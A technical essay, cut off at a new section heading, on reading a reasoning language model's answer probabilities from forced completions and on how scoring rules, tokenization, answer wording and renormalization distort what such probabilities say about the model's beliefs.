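# Forced-Completion Answer Probabilities as a Measure of What a Language Model Believes Mid-Reasoning

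## How a forced completion works and what "belief" could mean

A forced completion shows which answer a language model would give if it had to answer partway through its reasoning. A researcher interrupts the text the model is writing, adds a fixed phrase such as "the final answer is", and records the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as the continuation. Repeating this at many points in the same text gives a curve of an answer's probability from the bare question to the finished reasoning. Many researchers call this probability the model's confidence, or its belief. Whether it is accurate to do so depends partly on how they measure it (what they put in the prompt and which number they record) and partly on what they mean by "belief".

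### The procedure

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of an answer several tokens long is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it.

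Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. This text, the reasoning trace, ends with a special token, the end-of-thinking marker, and the answer comes after the marker. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, set out the forced completion for models of this type. It goes as follows:

1. The model writes a complete reasoning trace for a question, and the researcher divides the trace into units. Datta and colleagues use sentences; Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, use paragraphs.
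2. The researcher cuts the trace after one of the units and throws away the rest.
3. The end-of-thinking marker goes in at the cut, so that the model now has the kind of input after which it normally answers.
4. The answer prefix comes next. *STEP* (2026), a method for scoring reasoning step by step, uses "Final Answer:". *Conformal Thinking* (2026), a study of when to stop reasoning, uses a bold "Final Answer" heading and then the opening of the LaTeX command that draws a box around a result.
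5. The researcher runs the model on the whole sequence and either reads the probabilities at the next position or lets the model write its answer out.

The result is an estimate of

P(answer | question, partial trace, prefix).

The probability is conditional on everything to the right of the bar. The model generated the trace, but the researcher chose where to cut it and how to word the prefix.

Repeating the steps after every unit of reasoning, starting before any reasoning, produces a trajectory of answers. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, Datta and colleagues found that the top answer changed along the trajectory in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote 760 more tokens on average. These findings explain why their title uses the word "decide", though that word goes a step beyond what the procedure records.

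### Three numbers from one distribution

Suppose the question asks for a whole number. After the prefix, the model gives "12" a probability of 0.30 and "7" a probability of 0.10. The remaining 0.60 is spread over everything else the model might write, with no single item above 0.30. A researcher could report three different quantities from these probabilities.

Datta and colleagues record only the model's top answer, such as "12", for their multiple-choice and numeric questions. Their trajectories therefore don't show whether the model barely prefers that answer or is almost certain of it.

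The raw probability of "12" is 0.30. *Conformal Thinking* uses unrenormalized probabilities like this one. To compute one of its signals, it has the model generate an answer greedily, taking the most likely token at each step, and scores the resulting string.

If "12" and "7" are the listed answers, the renormalized probability of "12" is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. Boppana and colleagues take the model's scores for the four option letters of a multiple-choice question and rescale them to sum to one, which is equivalent. *STEP* also renormalizes, and its appendix says that the next-token distribution at this position "directly reflects" the model's preference among answers. That fairly describes a forced choice between "12" and "7", but it leaves out the remaining 0.60 of the probability. The renormalized figure would still be 0.75 if the model had given "12" a probability of 0.03 and "7"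 a probability of 0.01.

So one study may report a "confidence" of 0.30 where another would report 0.75 for the same model at the same cut. *Conformal Thinking* also evaluates a signal that isn't tied to a particular answer, the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how widely the probability is spread. In the example, the entropy depends heavily on how the leftover mass of 0.60 is distributed. It is about 1.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if three tokens have 0.20 each, and about 3.4 nats if sixty tokens have 0.01 each.

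The sampling settings also affect the measured probability. Temperature is a number that divides the model's scores before they become probabilities, and values below 1 favour the answer that was already most likely. At a temperature of 0.6, the ratio of "12" to "7" rises from 3 to about 6.2 and the renormalized probability of "12" rises from 0.75 to 0.86, but the top answer doesn't change.

### Where the method came from, and who can use it

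The technique began as a test of whether a model's written reasoning contributes to its answer or only accompanies a conclusion the model would have reached anyway, rather than as a measure of confidence. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) called this test early answering in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A 175-billion-parameter model trained to be a helpful assistant answered multiple-choice questions from eight test sets, with 100 samples of reasoning per question, averaging four sentences each. The researchers cut each sample off after each sentence in turn, asked for the single most likely answer in a new user turn, began the reply with a fixed phrase, and read the next-token probability of each option. (Their model's format had no end-of-thinking marker.) Then they counted how often the truncated reasoning led to the same answer as the complete reasoning.

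How often reasoning changed the final answer varied widely by task. It did so less than 10% of the time on two sets of school science questions and on OpenBookQA, another elementary science set, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. Greater reliance on the reasoning did not always mean a larger gain in accuracy. LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service examination, ranked second in reliance, but reasoning raised accuracy there by only about one percentage point.

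For this purpose the top answer is enough. Bias is also less of a problem when comparing two answers that follow the same question and opening phrase, since a habitual lean towards option C would affect both. A researcher who treats a probability of 0.75 from a single cut as a degree of belief has no second answer to offset such a bias.

Researchers now use forced completions for three purposes. The first is measurement. Boppana and colleagues, for example, measure how long a model keeps writing after its answer has settled. The second is to stop reasoning early and save computation. The third is to reward a model in training when its reasoning makes the reference answer more probable.

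Measuring answer probabilities with a forced completion requires access to token probabilities and control over how the answer starts. Anyone running an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, has both, which is why the studies above use Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, write that token probabilities are unavailable for closed models but can be approximated by repeated sampling. Even with sampling, the researcher must be able to insert a truncated trace and a prefix. The approximation is also coarse. With 100 samples, an estimate of a probability of 0.30 has a standard error of nearly 0.05, and an answer with a probability of one in a thousand will usually not appear.

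### Four things "belief" could mean

The word "belief" came into this literature without much ceremony. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, for instance, approximate a model's "internal beliefs" by the probabilities it gives when it answers directly, without reasoning. A reader can take such a phrase in at least four ways:

- the answer the model gives if its reasoning stops now;
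- the distribution of answers it would reach if it went on reasoning;
- an internal state that drives its later behaviour;
- a credence, the philosophers' term for a degree of confidence in a proposition, which has to meet standards of coherence and accuracy.

**If stopped now.** In this sense, a model's belief is how likely it would be to give each answer if its reasoning stopped now, which a forced completion measures almost by definition. However, the result can depend on how the reasoning is stopped. To test this, researchers can hold the trace fixed and vary the prefix, the format or the list of answers. If "12" has a probability of 0.30 after "Final Answer:" and 0.55 after "So the result is", the model may well favor the same answer in both cases, but the probability of that answer depends on the prefix.

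**If reasoning continues.** Resampling gives direct evidence of the answer the model would reach. It restarts the model from the cut a hundred times and counts the final answers. These can differ a good deal from the forced answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares the answer a forecasting model gives when it must skip its reasoning with the answer it reaches most often when it reasons freely. They agree on 67% of test questions, and on only 56% of the most recent subset. A disagreement doesn't make either measurement wrong, since reasoning is supposed to change the answer sometimes.

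The probability a model reports depends partly on the reasoning it has already written. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per subject area, then asked for a numerical probability several times after each passage. Typically, about half of the variation in the replies to a case came from which passage preceded the question. A forced completion measures the answer probabilities at one point in one such passage, while resampling from an early cut averages over the ways the reasoning could continue from there.

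**A state that drives behaviour.** Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, call this requirement "use": the model must use the state, in a role that suits a belief, when it works out what to write. They propose using a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, to find a pattern that separates true statements from false ones. The researcher then alters the pattern and checks whether the model's performance degrades. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied these standards and found that pushing activations along directions that separate true from false statements reliably changed what large models did.

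That is evidence for some belief-like state, but it doesn't show that a forced completion measures it. The forced answer comes after several added tokens, and the model does further computation at each one. Boppana and colleagues note that these extra passes let the model gather information from the trace before it names an option. The model could therefore form an answer during the added tokens, using text it had not yet used, and that answer could play no part in what it would have written next. To rule this out, one would have to change the internal state at the cut and see whether the forced answer and the free continuation shift together.

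### Can a token probability be a credence?

The fourth meaning is the most demanding, and philosophers disagree about whether token probabilities could satisfy it. Keeling and Street (2024) note in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that a model assigns probabilities to tokens, whereas a credence concerns a proposition, so inferring credences from token probabilities requires a "bridge principle". They try three such principles on the question of whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

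The simple principle takes the model's credence to be the probability of "Yes". But "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" affirm the same proposition, so singling out one of them is arbitrary. The additive principle instead sums the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens. The model also gives some probability to tokens like "triangle" and "Basingstoke", so the totals for yes and no add up to less than one. The normalised principle divides the affirmative total by the combined total for yes and no. This rightly discards "triangle", but it also discards "probably" and "unsure", which express reasonable attitudes to the question. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to merge a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one degree of confidence. Rewording the question also changes the probabilities under all three principles.

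The raw probability of 0.30 in the example above relies on the simple principle. The 0.75 is a cruder version of the normalised principle, since it divides by the total probability of the listed answers without first adding up each answer's variants. The objection about "probably" is somewhat weaker for a forced completion, because an opened answer box leaves little room for hedging. The objection about rewording still applies in full, to the prefix as much as to the question.

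Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, take the opposite view on measurement and derive strength of belief from next-token probabilities alone. But they are stricter about which models have beliefs. They argue that a belief is defective if it is false, while the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are defective only if they predict text badly. On their view, such a model may represent the world without believing anything, though further training that rewards truthful answers can turn those states into beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein reject this kind of inference from what a system was optimised for to how it works. They point out that evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans track the truth in at least some domains. Hofweber and colleagues would answer that even if an accurate picture of the world helps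 a model predict text, the model's states still don't have to be true to meet their standard. The two groups disagree about whether a state is a belief because of what it does or because of what it is supposed to do.

Training on rewards for correct answers could, on Hofweber and colleagues' account, make a model a believer, but Wagner and Abend think the same training makes its token probabilities unfit to serve as probabilities of events. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Someone who wants to guess the next toss correctly as often as possible should say "heads" every time, so the ideal guesser gives "heads" a probability of 1. Similarly, a model rewarded for right answers does best to put all its probability on the most likely answer, even when that answer has a 70% chance of being right. In practice, a penalty for straying too far from the original model keeps it from going that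 far. The probability read from a forced completion therefore lies somewhere between a guess and an estimate, and we can't tell where from the number alone. Wagner and Abend would rather have the model state its probabilities in words or figures.

Smolin and Wilder avoid some of these problems by treating belief as a single hidden quantity per case, rather than as any one output, and testing whether it predicts the model's responses to 16 different prompts, including probability questions, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. For highly capable models, the fitted quantity ranked the responses to a pair of cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time. In the best models, one stated probability recovered over 90% of that predictive power. Smolin and Wilder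 did not test forced-answer probabilities, but their method applies directly to them. By this standard, the probability read at a cut counts as a belief to the extent that it predicts what the model says and chooses when asked in other ways from the same point. Keeling and Street, however, hold that researchers who attribute credences to models mean real mental states, and a quantity can predict responses well without being one.

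Coherence also applies over time, and this version is the most relevant to a trajectory. A rational reasoner should not be able to predict which way it will change its mind, so the average of its future credences should equal its present one. *Martingale Score* turns this property into a metric for model reasoning. Suppose the forced completion gives "12" a renormalized probability of 0.75, and the researcher then continues the reasoning many times from that point, taking a second reading later in each continuation. The second readings should average 0.75. If they average 0.95, the first reading was predictably too low. *From Drift to Coherence* finds such violations when a model answers the same question repeatedly, with answers that drift at first and later settle. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any requirement over time should apply to language models, so a failure here is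 clearer evidence against rational credence than against belief as such.

### Calibration

Accuracy is easier to test. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

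ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

If a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to each of 50 answers and gets 40 right, and assigns 0.60 to each of 50 more and gets 30 right, the gaps between probability and accuracy are 0.10 and 0. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.05, because the groups are the same size.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that assigns 0.70 to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore ask that credences be accurate under a strictly proper scoring rule. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which penalises uninformative forecasts as well as miscalibrated ones. Keeling and Street also raise a concern from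 the machine-learning literature that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person.

High confidence can also come from repetition. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes a small experiment in which Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, was asked to reason further and answer again with its earlier reasoning and answers still in view. After one round, the probability of its answer rose almost to 1, with no gain in accuracy. The same effect can occur in forced completions late in a trace, because the model has often already written down its answer by then. A reading of 0.99 at that point may predict the model's final answer very well even if it is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. An ECE therefore means little unless the study specifies whether success is a correct answer or a match with the model's final answer.

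## What the arithmetic of string probabilities implies

A forced completion gives the probability of a string of tokens, but a belief is about an answer, which can usually be written as several different strings. Some of the resulting errors can be deduced from the definitions alone, but measuring their size requires running a model.

### Length

Suppose that after the answer prefix a model may write "12" or "0.5". The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, keeps "12" whole but splits "0.5" into "0", "." and "5". The model gives "12" a probability of 0.40. It gives "0" a probability of 0.50, then "." a probability of 0.90 once "0" is in place, and "5" a probability of 0.80 after "0.". The probability of "0.5" is therefore

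0.50 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.36,

and "12" is the more probable of the two.

Yet a model that decodes greedily will write "0.5". It picks "0" first, because 0.50 is more than 0.40, then "." and "5", each the most likely next token. So two researchers can report different "top answers" from the same cut if one ranks whole strings and the other uses greedy decoding.

A product of numbers below 1 shrinks with every factor. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60, even though the model was close to certain at every step. Researchers who compare answers of different lengths often rescale to offset this. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a standard for scoring models on multiple-choice tests, set out the usual options. The plain score is the logarithm of the product, which equals the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Dividing that sum by the number of tokens gives a per-token score, and dividing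 it by the number of characters gives a per-character score. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, a method that trains models on the probability of a reference answer, take the ordinary average of the token probabilities instead. Here are all four for the example, with the logarithms converted back to the scale from 0 to 1:

| Score | Calculation | "12" | "0.5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | product of the token probabilities | 0.40 | 0.36 |
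| Per token | product to the power 1/(number of tokens), the geometric mean | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Per character | product to the power 1/(number of characters) | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Mean probability | arithmetic mean of the token probabilities | 0.40 | 0.73 |

Only the summed score puts "12" first, and only the summed row contains probabilities. The per-token scores cannot be probabilities because they add up to 1.11 for two answers that exclude each other. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) likewise note in a footnote to *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that answer scores are true probabilities of the model only when they come from unnormalized log-probabilities.

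If the question is how often the model would write an exact string, the summed score is right to penalize length. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why dividing by length might still help. First, models may give slightly too much probability to irrelevant tokens at each step, and these losses multiply. If 5% is lost per token, a ten-token answer loses about 40% of its probability. Second, common tokenizers produce tokens of roughly equal frequency, so the number of tokens is a crude estimate of how rare a string is in general, and dividing by it makes some allowance for rarity.

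The per-token score gives every token equal weight, including tokens that follow automatically from the ones before. If an answer's first token has a probability of 0.10 and its other nine are nearly certain, the model would write that answer about one time in ten, but its per-token score is 0.79. The same threshold on this score also corresponds to different string probabilities for answers of different lengths. A score of 0.90 corresponds to a string probability of 0.90 for one token, 0.59 for five and 0.35 for ten.

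*Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge that models hold but fail to express, defines both the product and the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to model behaviour, uses the geometric mean. When a question calls for reasoning, it computes the mean after the model's own reasoning, which is close to a forced completion at the end of a trace. *LUMOS* interprets the result as the model's relative preference for an answer. This is fair for answers of similar length and predictability, but not for comparing a short answer with one that ends in a long run of tokens that are easy to predict from the earlier ones.

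Per-character scoring applies the same idea but divides by the number of characters. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) supports the closely related division by bytes because the divisor no longer depends on how a particular tokenizer splits the text. But the rule assumes that a longer spelling should get a larger correction, which is sometimes wrong. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 0.55 and "yes" 0.45. Divided by the number of letters, the log-probabilities are −0.30 for "no" and −0.27 for "yes", so "yes" wins because it has one more letter. If the count includes the space before each word, "no" wins by less than 0.001. Gu and colleagues recommend no normalization for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

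Yu and colleagues chose the arithmetic mean because a single unlikely token can greatly change the product. Their example compares an answer with token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 with one at 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, a fivefold difference, while the means are 0.54 and 0.55. But in the first answer, the 0.7 and 0.9 are probabilities the model gives after the researcher has supplied a first token that the model itself would have written once in a hundred tries. They measure how well the model can finish an answer someone else has started. The mean gives each later token the same weight as the first, so in a long answer the later tokens together count much more than the first.

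### Several strings for one answer

A model can write one half as "0.5", ".5", "1/2", "50%" or a LaTeX fraction. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, so any probability the model assigns to "1/2" leaves less for "0.5". Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. In their standard example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The listed answer is "whirlpool bath", but a model is much more likely to say "bathtub", so a wrong but common string such as "puddle" can be more probable than the listed answer. Even a small change of wording can have a large effect. As a reason for a bar's closing, GPT-3 assigned "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, a 55-fold difference in probability if the logarithms are natural.

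Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, turned the idea into a quantity. For each listed answer, take the total probability of all the strings that mean the same thing and subtract the probability of the listed string. Adding these differences over the list gives the probability lost to synonyms:

lost probability = Σ [P(all wordings of the answer) − P(listed wording)].

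The total probability of an answer's unlisted synonyms is usually impossible to compute, because nobody has a complete list of wordings. But it is at most 1 − M, where M is the total probability of the listed strings.

The ceiling leads to a useful test. Let p₁ be the probability of the leading answer and p₂ that of the runner-up. The worst case for the leader is that all the unlisted probability belongs to other wordings of the runner-up, which would bring the runner-up to p₂ + (1 − M). The leader still wins if

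1 − M < p₁ − p₂.

In Wiegreffe and colleagues' example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other strings. Even if all of that 0.10 went to synonyms of "puddle", its total would reach only 0.45, so synonyms cannot change the top answer.

This guarantee covers the ranking of the listed answers but not the size of the belief. The total for "whirlpool bath" in all its wordings could be anything from 0.55 to 0.65. The test also has to use raw probabilities. In the previous section's example, "12" had 0.30, "7" had 0.10 and everything else had 0.60. The gap of 0.20 is smaller than 0.60, so wordings such as "seven" and "7.0" could in principle reverse the order. Renormalizing the figures to 0.75 and 0.25 hides the remaining 0.60, so the test would always appear to pass.

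Holtzman and colleagues' own remedy is to divide by how likely each string was in the first place. They call it domain conditional pointwise mutual information:

score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | a short generic phrase).

The generic phrase is usually the end of the prompt. For CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, it is "? the answer is:". In a forced completion, the natural choice would be the answer prefix alone, with no question or trace. Suppose "0.5" has a probability of 0.30 after the trace and 0.010 after the bare prefix, and "1/2" has 0.06 and 0.002. Dividing the first probability by the second gives both a score of 30. The correction has removed the model's preference for decimals, and the two wordings of one half no longer compete. If "7" has 0.10 after the trace and 0.020 after the bare prefix, it scores 5.

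A score of 30 is not a probability. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that one could in principle rescale such scores to sum to one, but this would require summing over every possible string, which takes far too much computation and would depend on the very rare strings whose probabilities models estimate worst. Rescaling over the listed answers alone is easy, but the resulting numbers look like probabilities without being the model's own.

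A deeper problem with treating the corrected score as a belief is that it measures how much the question and trace have raised an answer's probability, not how high that probability is. An answer that climbs from 0.0001 to 0.01 scores 100, while one that climbs from 0.50 to 0.90 scores 1.8. By Bayes' theorem, P(answer | question) / P(answer) equals P(question | answer) / P(question), and P(question) is the same for every answer, so the corrected score ranks answers by how probable each would make the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues add that an answer that suits many different questions gets an artificially low score, and that the answer with the highest corrected score is not guaranteed to be the most probable one once all synonyms are counted. The correction may still be a good way to pick an option in a test.

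### One string, many token sequences

A string's probability can also be split among several token sequences. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a vocabulary of six tokens (a, ab, b, c, ca and cab). The string "cab" can be one token, ca followed by b, c followed by ab, or three single letters. All four sequences produce the same word, so the probability that the model writes "cab" is the sum of their probabilities. The usual practice is to score only the sequence the tokenizer would produce by default.

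Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argued that the sum over all tokenisations is the more principled quantity because it reflects the model without the constraint of its tokenizer. They also noted that it can't be computed exactly for long texts, since the number of token sequences grows exponentially with length. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, counted more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to split their own abstract with Llama 2's tokenizer. They proved that computing the sum is #P-hard in general, which is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Researchers therefore estimate it by importance sampling, in which they draw random ways of splitting the text, divide each one's probability by the probability of drawing it, and average the results.

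The hardness result matters less for forced answers because a researcher could score every possible way of splitting a short answer into tokens. The word "Tokens" has 52 possible splits under the Llama 2 tokenizer, and a numerical answer of two or three characters has only a handful.

Counting the other token sequences also tends to change the probability little. Chirkova and colleagues tested GPT-2 and BLOOM, two older open models, and found that it usually improved the log-likelihood of a text by less than 0.5%, rising to 1 or 2% for text with long, rare words or text unlike the training data. If the same percentages applied to a single answer, a probability of 0.36 would become 0.362 with a 0.5% improvement and 0.367 with a 2% improvement. Geh and colleagues likewise found nearly all the probability on the default sequence in most cases. When they used estimates of the sum for question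 answering, accuracy changed by between −0.8 and +5.7 points after they had tuned the number of samples. The gains appeared before the estimates had settled, so they cannot come from the true sum, which was almost the same as the default probability.

The default split into tokens sometimes holds little of a string's probability. For the invented-looking word "Hypnopaturist", Geh and colleagues found that the default split held 0.0004 of the word's total probability and another split held 0.9948. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) reports that counting the alternative splits significantly improved four newer models' predictions of Wikipedia text, and that the likeliest split was often not the default. Short, common answers such as "12" are probably safe, but chemical names, rare surnames and answers in code are worth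 checking.

Geh and colleagues found that the longer the text a model generates, the more often the text departs somewhere from the tokenizer's default split, mostly in code and in languages other than English. Cutting a reasoning trace as text and tokenizing it again may therefore give the model a different token sequence from the one it wrote. Keeping the original token IDs avoids this.

### Where the prefix ends and the answer begins

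Much larger errors can arise at the join between the answer prefix and the answer. Vieira and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with the beginning of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the", and the next token had a 0.98 probability of being " one". When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The cause is that GPT-2 has a single token for "one" with a space in front. In its training data, a space followed by "one" is almost always encoded as that token. After a separate space token, the model therefore expects something that doesn't merge with the space, which rules out "one". Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, show the same effect inside a word. After " natural language processin", Llama 3.2 gives "g" a probability of 0.002, because "processing" always appeared whole in training. Larger models do no better, and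 Xu and colleagues suspect that some do worse because they have learned the tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly.

English prose mostly avoids this problem. Tokens in common vocabularies may begin with a space but don't end with one, so a prompt that stops after a complete word, with no trailing space, ends on a token boundary. Chat formats also avoid it, because special markers separate the user's text from the reply. A forced completion loses part of that protection, because the answer prefix comes after the end-of-thinking marker and the answer therefore continues ordinary text instead of following a special marker.

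Mathematical formatting looks like the riskiest case. Xu and colleagues found that in computer code, more than half of the points just after a punctuation mark fall inside a token for six of the seven tokenizers they examined. A prefix that opens a LaTeX answer box, like the one in *Conformal Thinking*, ends with an opening brace. If the tokenizer has a single token for a brace followed by a backslash, the prefix forces a split that the tokenizer would never make before an answer that starts with a backslash, such as a LaTeX fraction. A plain "0.5" avoids this problem, so the prefix would make the model favor decimals, and a researcher tracking the fraction would see a low probability for reasons unrelated to the mathematics.

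Token healing is one repair. It removes the last token of the prompt and requires the model's next token to begin with the removed text. This works for the proverb, but it can fail when the bad split starts more than one token back. Vieira and colleagues show this with "Hello, worl", where the method removes the final "l" and the model puts the same "l" back. Exact methods, including theirs, include every token sequence that begins with the given characters and weight each by its probability.

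The researcher also has to look up the probability of the right token. Most tokenizers have one token for "A" at the start of a line and another for "A" after a space. Gu and colleagues put a space before each option letter in the question so that the question and answer use the same token for each letter. Reading the probability of the bare "A" after "Answer:", when the model is about to write the version with a space, could make a confident model look uncertain.

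Some studies save computation by reading only the first token of each answer. That probability belongs to every answer that starts with the token:

P(first token) = sum of P(answer) over all answers that begin with it.

In the earlier example "0" has a probability of 0.50, which covers "0.5", "0.25" and "0" itself. If the listed answers are "0.5" and "0.25", both get 0.50, and the reading cannot tell them apart. Negative numbers share a minus sign, and LaTeX answers often share a backslash. Whether "2" and "200" collide depends on the tokenizer, as Wiegreffe and colleagues point out: one that splits numbers into digits starts both with "2", and one that has a token for "200" doesn't. The entropy of the next token has the same weakness. A model may be certain that its answer starts with a minus sign and undecided about everything after it. Option letters avoid the problem, which is one reason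 to trust forced completions more on multiple-choice questions than on open ones. (A later section takes up collisions found in real traces.)

Scoring the whole string doesn't entirely solve the problem, because the string also needs an end symbol. Vieira and colleagues distinguish the probability that a text begins with certain characters from the probability that it consists of only those characters. Without an end symbol, the product of token probabilities for "12" includes the probability of "12.5" and of any other answer that continues from the token "12". If the list contains both "12" and "12.5", the researcher counts the probability of "12.5" twice, and the total for the list can exceed one. Wiegreffe and colleagues' bound therefore requires that no listed answer begin with another. At most 24 of the 1,140 questions they took from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, broke this condition,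 many of them with numerical answers. In a boxed answer, the closing brace can serve as the end symbol if the researcher includes it in the product.

### Renormalization

Renormalized probabilities leave out the probability of everything unlisted, as shown in the previous section. For example, raw probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 become 0.67 and 0.33, although the model was 97% likely to write something else. Qian and colleagues call the correct option's raw probability the "answer probability" and its renormalized probability the "conditional answer probability".

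Renormalization assumes that the unlisted probability would otherwise go to the listed answers in proportion to what they already have. This assumption can fail badly when the same answer can be written in more than one way. Suppose the model gives "1/2" a probability of 0.50, "0.5" a probability of 0.02 and "12" a probability of 0.03, and the researcher lists only the last two. Renormalization gives 0.40 for "0.5" and 0.60 for "12", even though the model's total probability for one half is 0.52, about 17 times its probability for twelve.

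The denominator also changes along a trace. Suppose two answers have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 at an early cut, and 0.02 and 0.001 at a later one. The leader's renormalized probability rises from 0.75 to 0.95, while its raw probability falls by a factor of 15. The model may have ruled out the second answer and become likely to write a sentence before giving the first, or it may have found a third answer that isn't on the list. Reporting the raw total would at least let readers see that something had happened, and it requires no extra computation because the researcher has already calculated the total to renormalize.

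Renormalizing length-normalized scores makes them sum to one, but the results don't correspond to the frequency of anything the model would do. The per-token scores for "12" and "0.5" were 0.40 and 0.71, which rescale to 0.36 and 0.64, while the true shares are 0.53 and 0.47.

### What cancels when one answer is followed through a trace

Most of the trouble so far comes from comparing different answers. A researcher who follows one answer string from cut to cut avoids a good part of it. Let B be the probability that a distortion-free reading would give the answer at a particular cut, and let k be the factor by which wording or a badly placed token boundary scales it. The reading is P = B × k. Between an earlier cut 1 and a later cut 2,

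log P₂ − log P₁ = (log B₂ − log B₁) + (log k₂ − log k₁).

If k is the same at both cuts, the last bracket is zero, so the change in the reading equals the change in B and the researcher doesn't need to know k.

For the same reason, the choice between scoring rules matters much less. The string has a fixed number of tokens and characters, and a fixed prior probability when measured after Holtzman and colleagues' generic phrase. Dividing a log-probability by a constant, or subtracting a constant from it, cannot change which cut has the highest score. Holtzman and colleagues rearranged COPA, a test about causes and effects, so that the model scored one fixed sentence after different contexts. The summed, per-token and prior-corrected scores then gave identical accuracy at every model size.

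Averaging over tokens distorts the size of a change in an answer's probability more readily than its direction. If the probability of a three-token answer rises eightfold, the geometric mean of its token probabilities only doubles, so per-token curves for answers of different lengths are not on a common scale. The arithmetic mean can even reverse the direction. Suppose the token probabilities are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 at one cut and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 at the next. The product rises from 0.081 to 0.125, while the arithmetic mean falls from 0.63 to 0.50.

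Cancelling k also requires logarithms. If k is 0.5 and B rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the reading rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Both quadruple, so both log differences are 1.39, but the plain difference is 0.6 for B and 0.3 for the reading. Yu and colleagues subtract the reference answer's score without reasoning from its score with reasoning, and they don't take logarithms. For a one-token answer, a constant factor of 0.5 would therefore halve their reward. A rule that stops the reasoning when the probability passes 0.9 has a worse problem, because it uses the probability itself rather than the change in it. If k is 0.8, the reading can never pass 0.8, so the rule would never stop the model, however sure it became.

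All this depends on k staying constant, which is doubtful in a reasoning trace because models tend to repeat the notation they have just used. Suppose the model gives the answer one half a total probability of 0.80 throughout. Just before the first cut, the trace has written "0.5", and nine-tenths of the total goes to that string, so the reading is 0.72. The trace then switches to "1/2", and at the second cut only a tenth of the total goes to "0.5", so the reading is 0.08. The reading has fallen ninefold, a log difference of −2.2, even though the total probability of one half has not changed.

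Adding the probabilities of "0.5" and "1/2" at each cut gives 0.80 both times, so a switch between the two forms doesn't look like a change of answer. Renormalizing "0.5" against a rival answer doesn't solve this problem. If "2" has a probability of 0.10 at both cuts, the share of "0.5" falls from 0.88 to 0.44 and the model seems to have changed its answer. A single correction by prior likelihood doesn't help either, because it divides both readings by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged. Summing suits numerical answers because a short list of forms will often cover most of the probability, and the raw total shows how much the list has missed.

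k can change even if the trace never switches notation. Before the trace contains an answer, the model could write it in several forms, but once "0.5" has appeared several times, the model will almost certainly use that form again. Suppose the total stays at 0.80 while k, the share going to "0.5", rises from 40% to 95%. The reading climbs from 0.32 to 0.76, which looks like growing confidence in the answer, although the model has only settled on how to write it. If the researcher is tracking a reference answer written as "1/2", the same reasoning produces a falling curve.

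## Experiments that change the scoring and keep the question fixed

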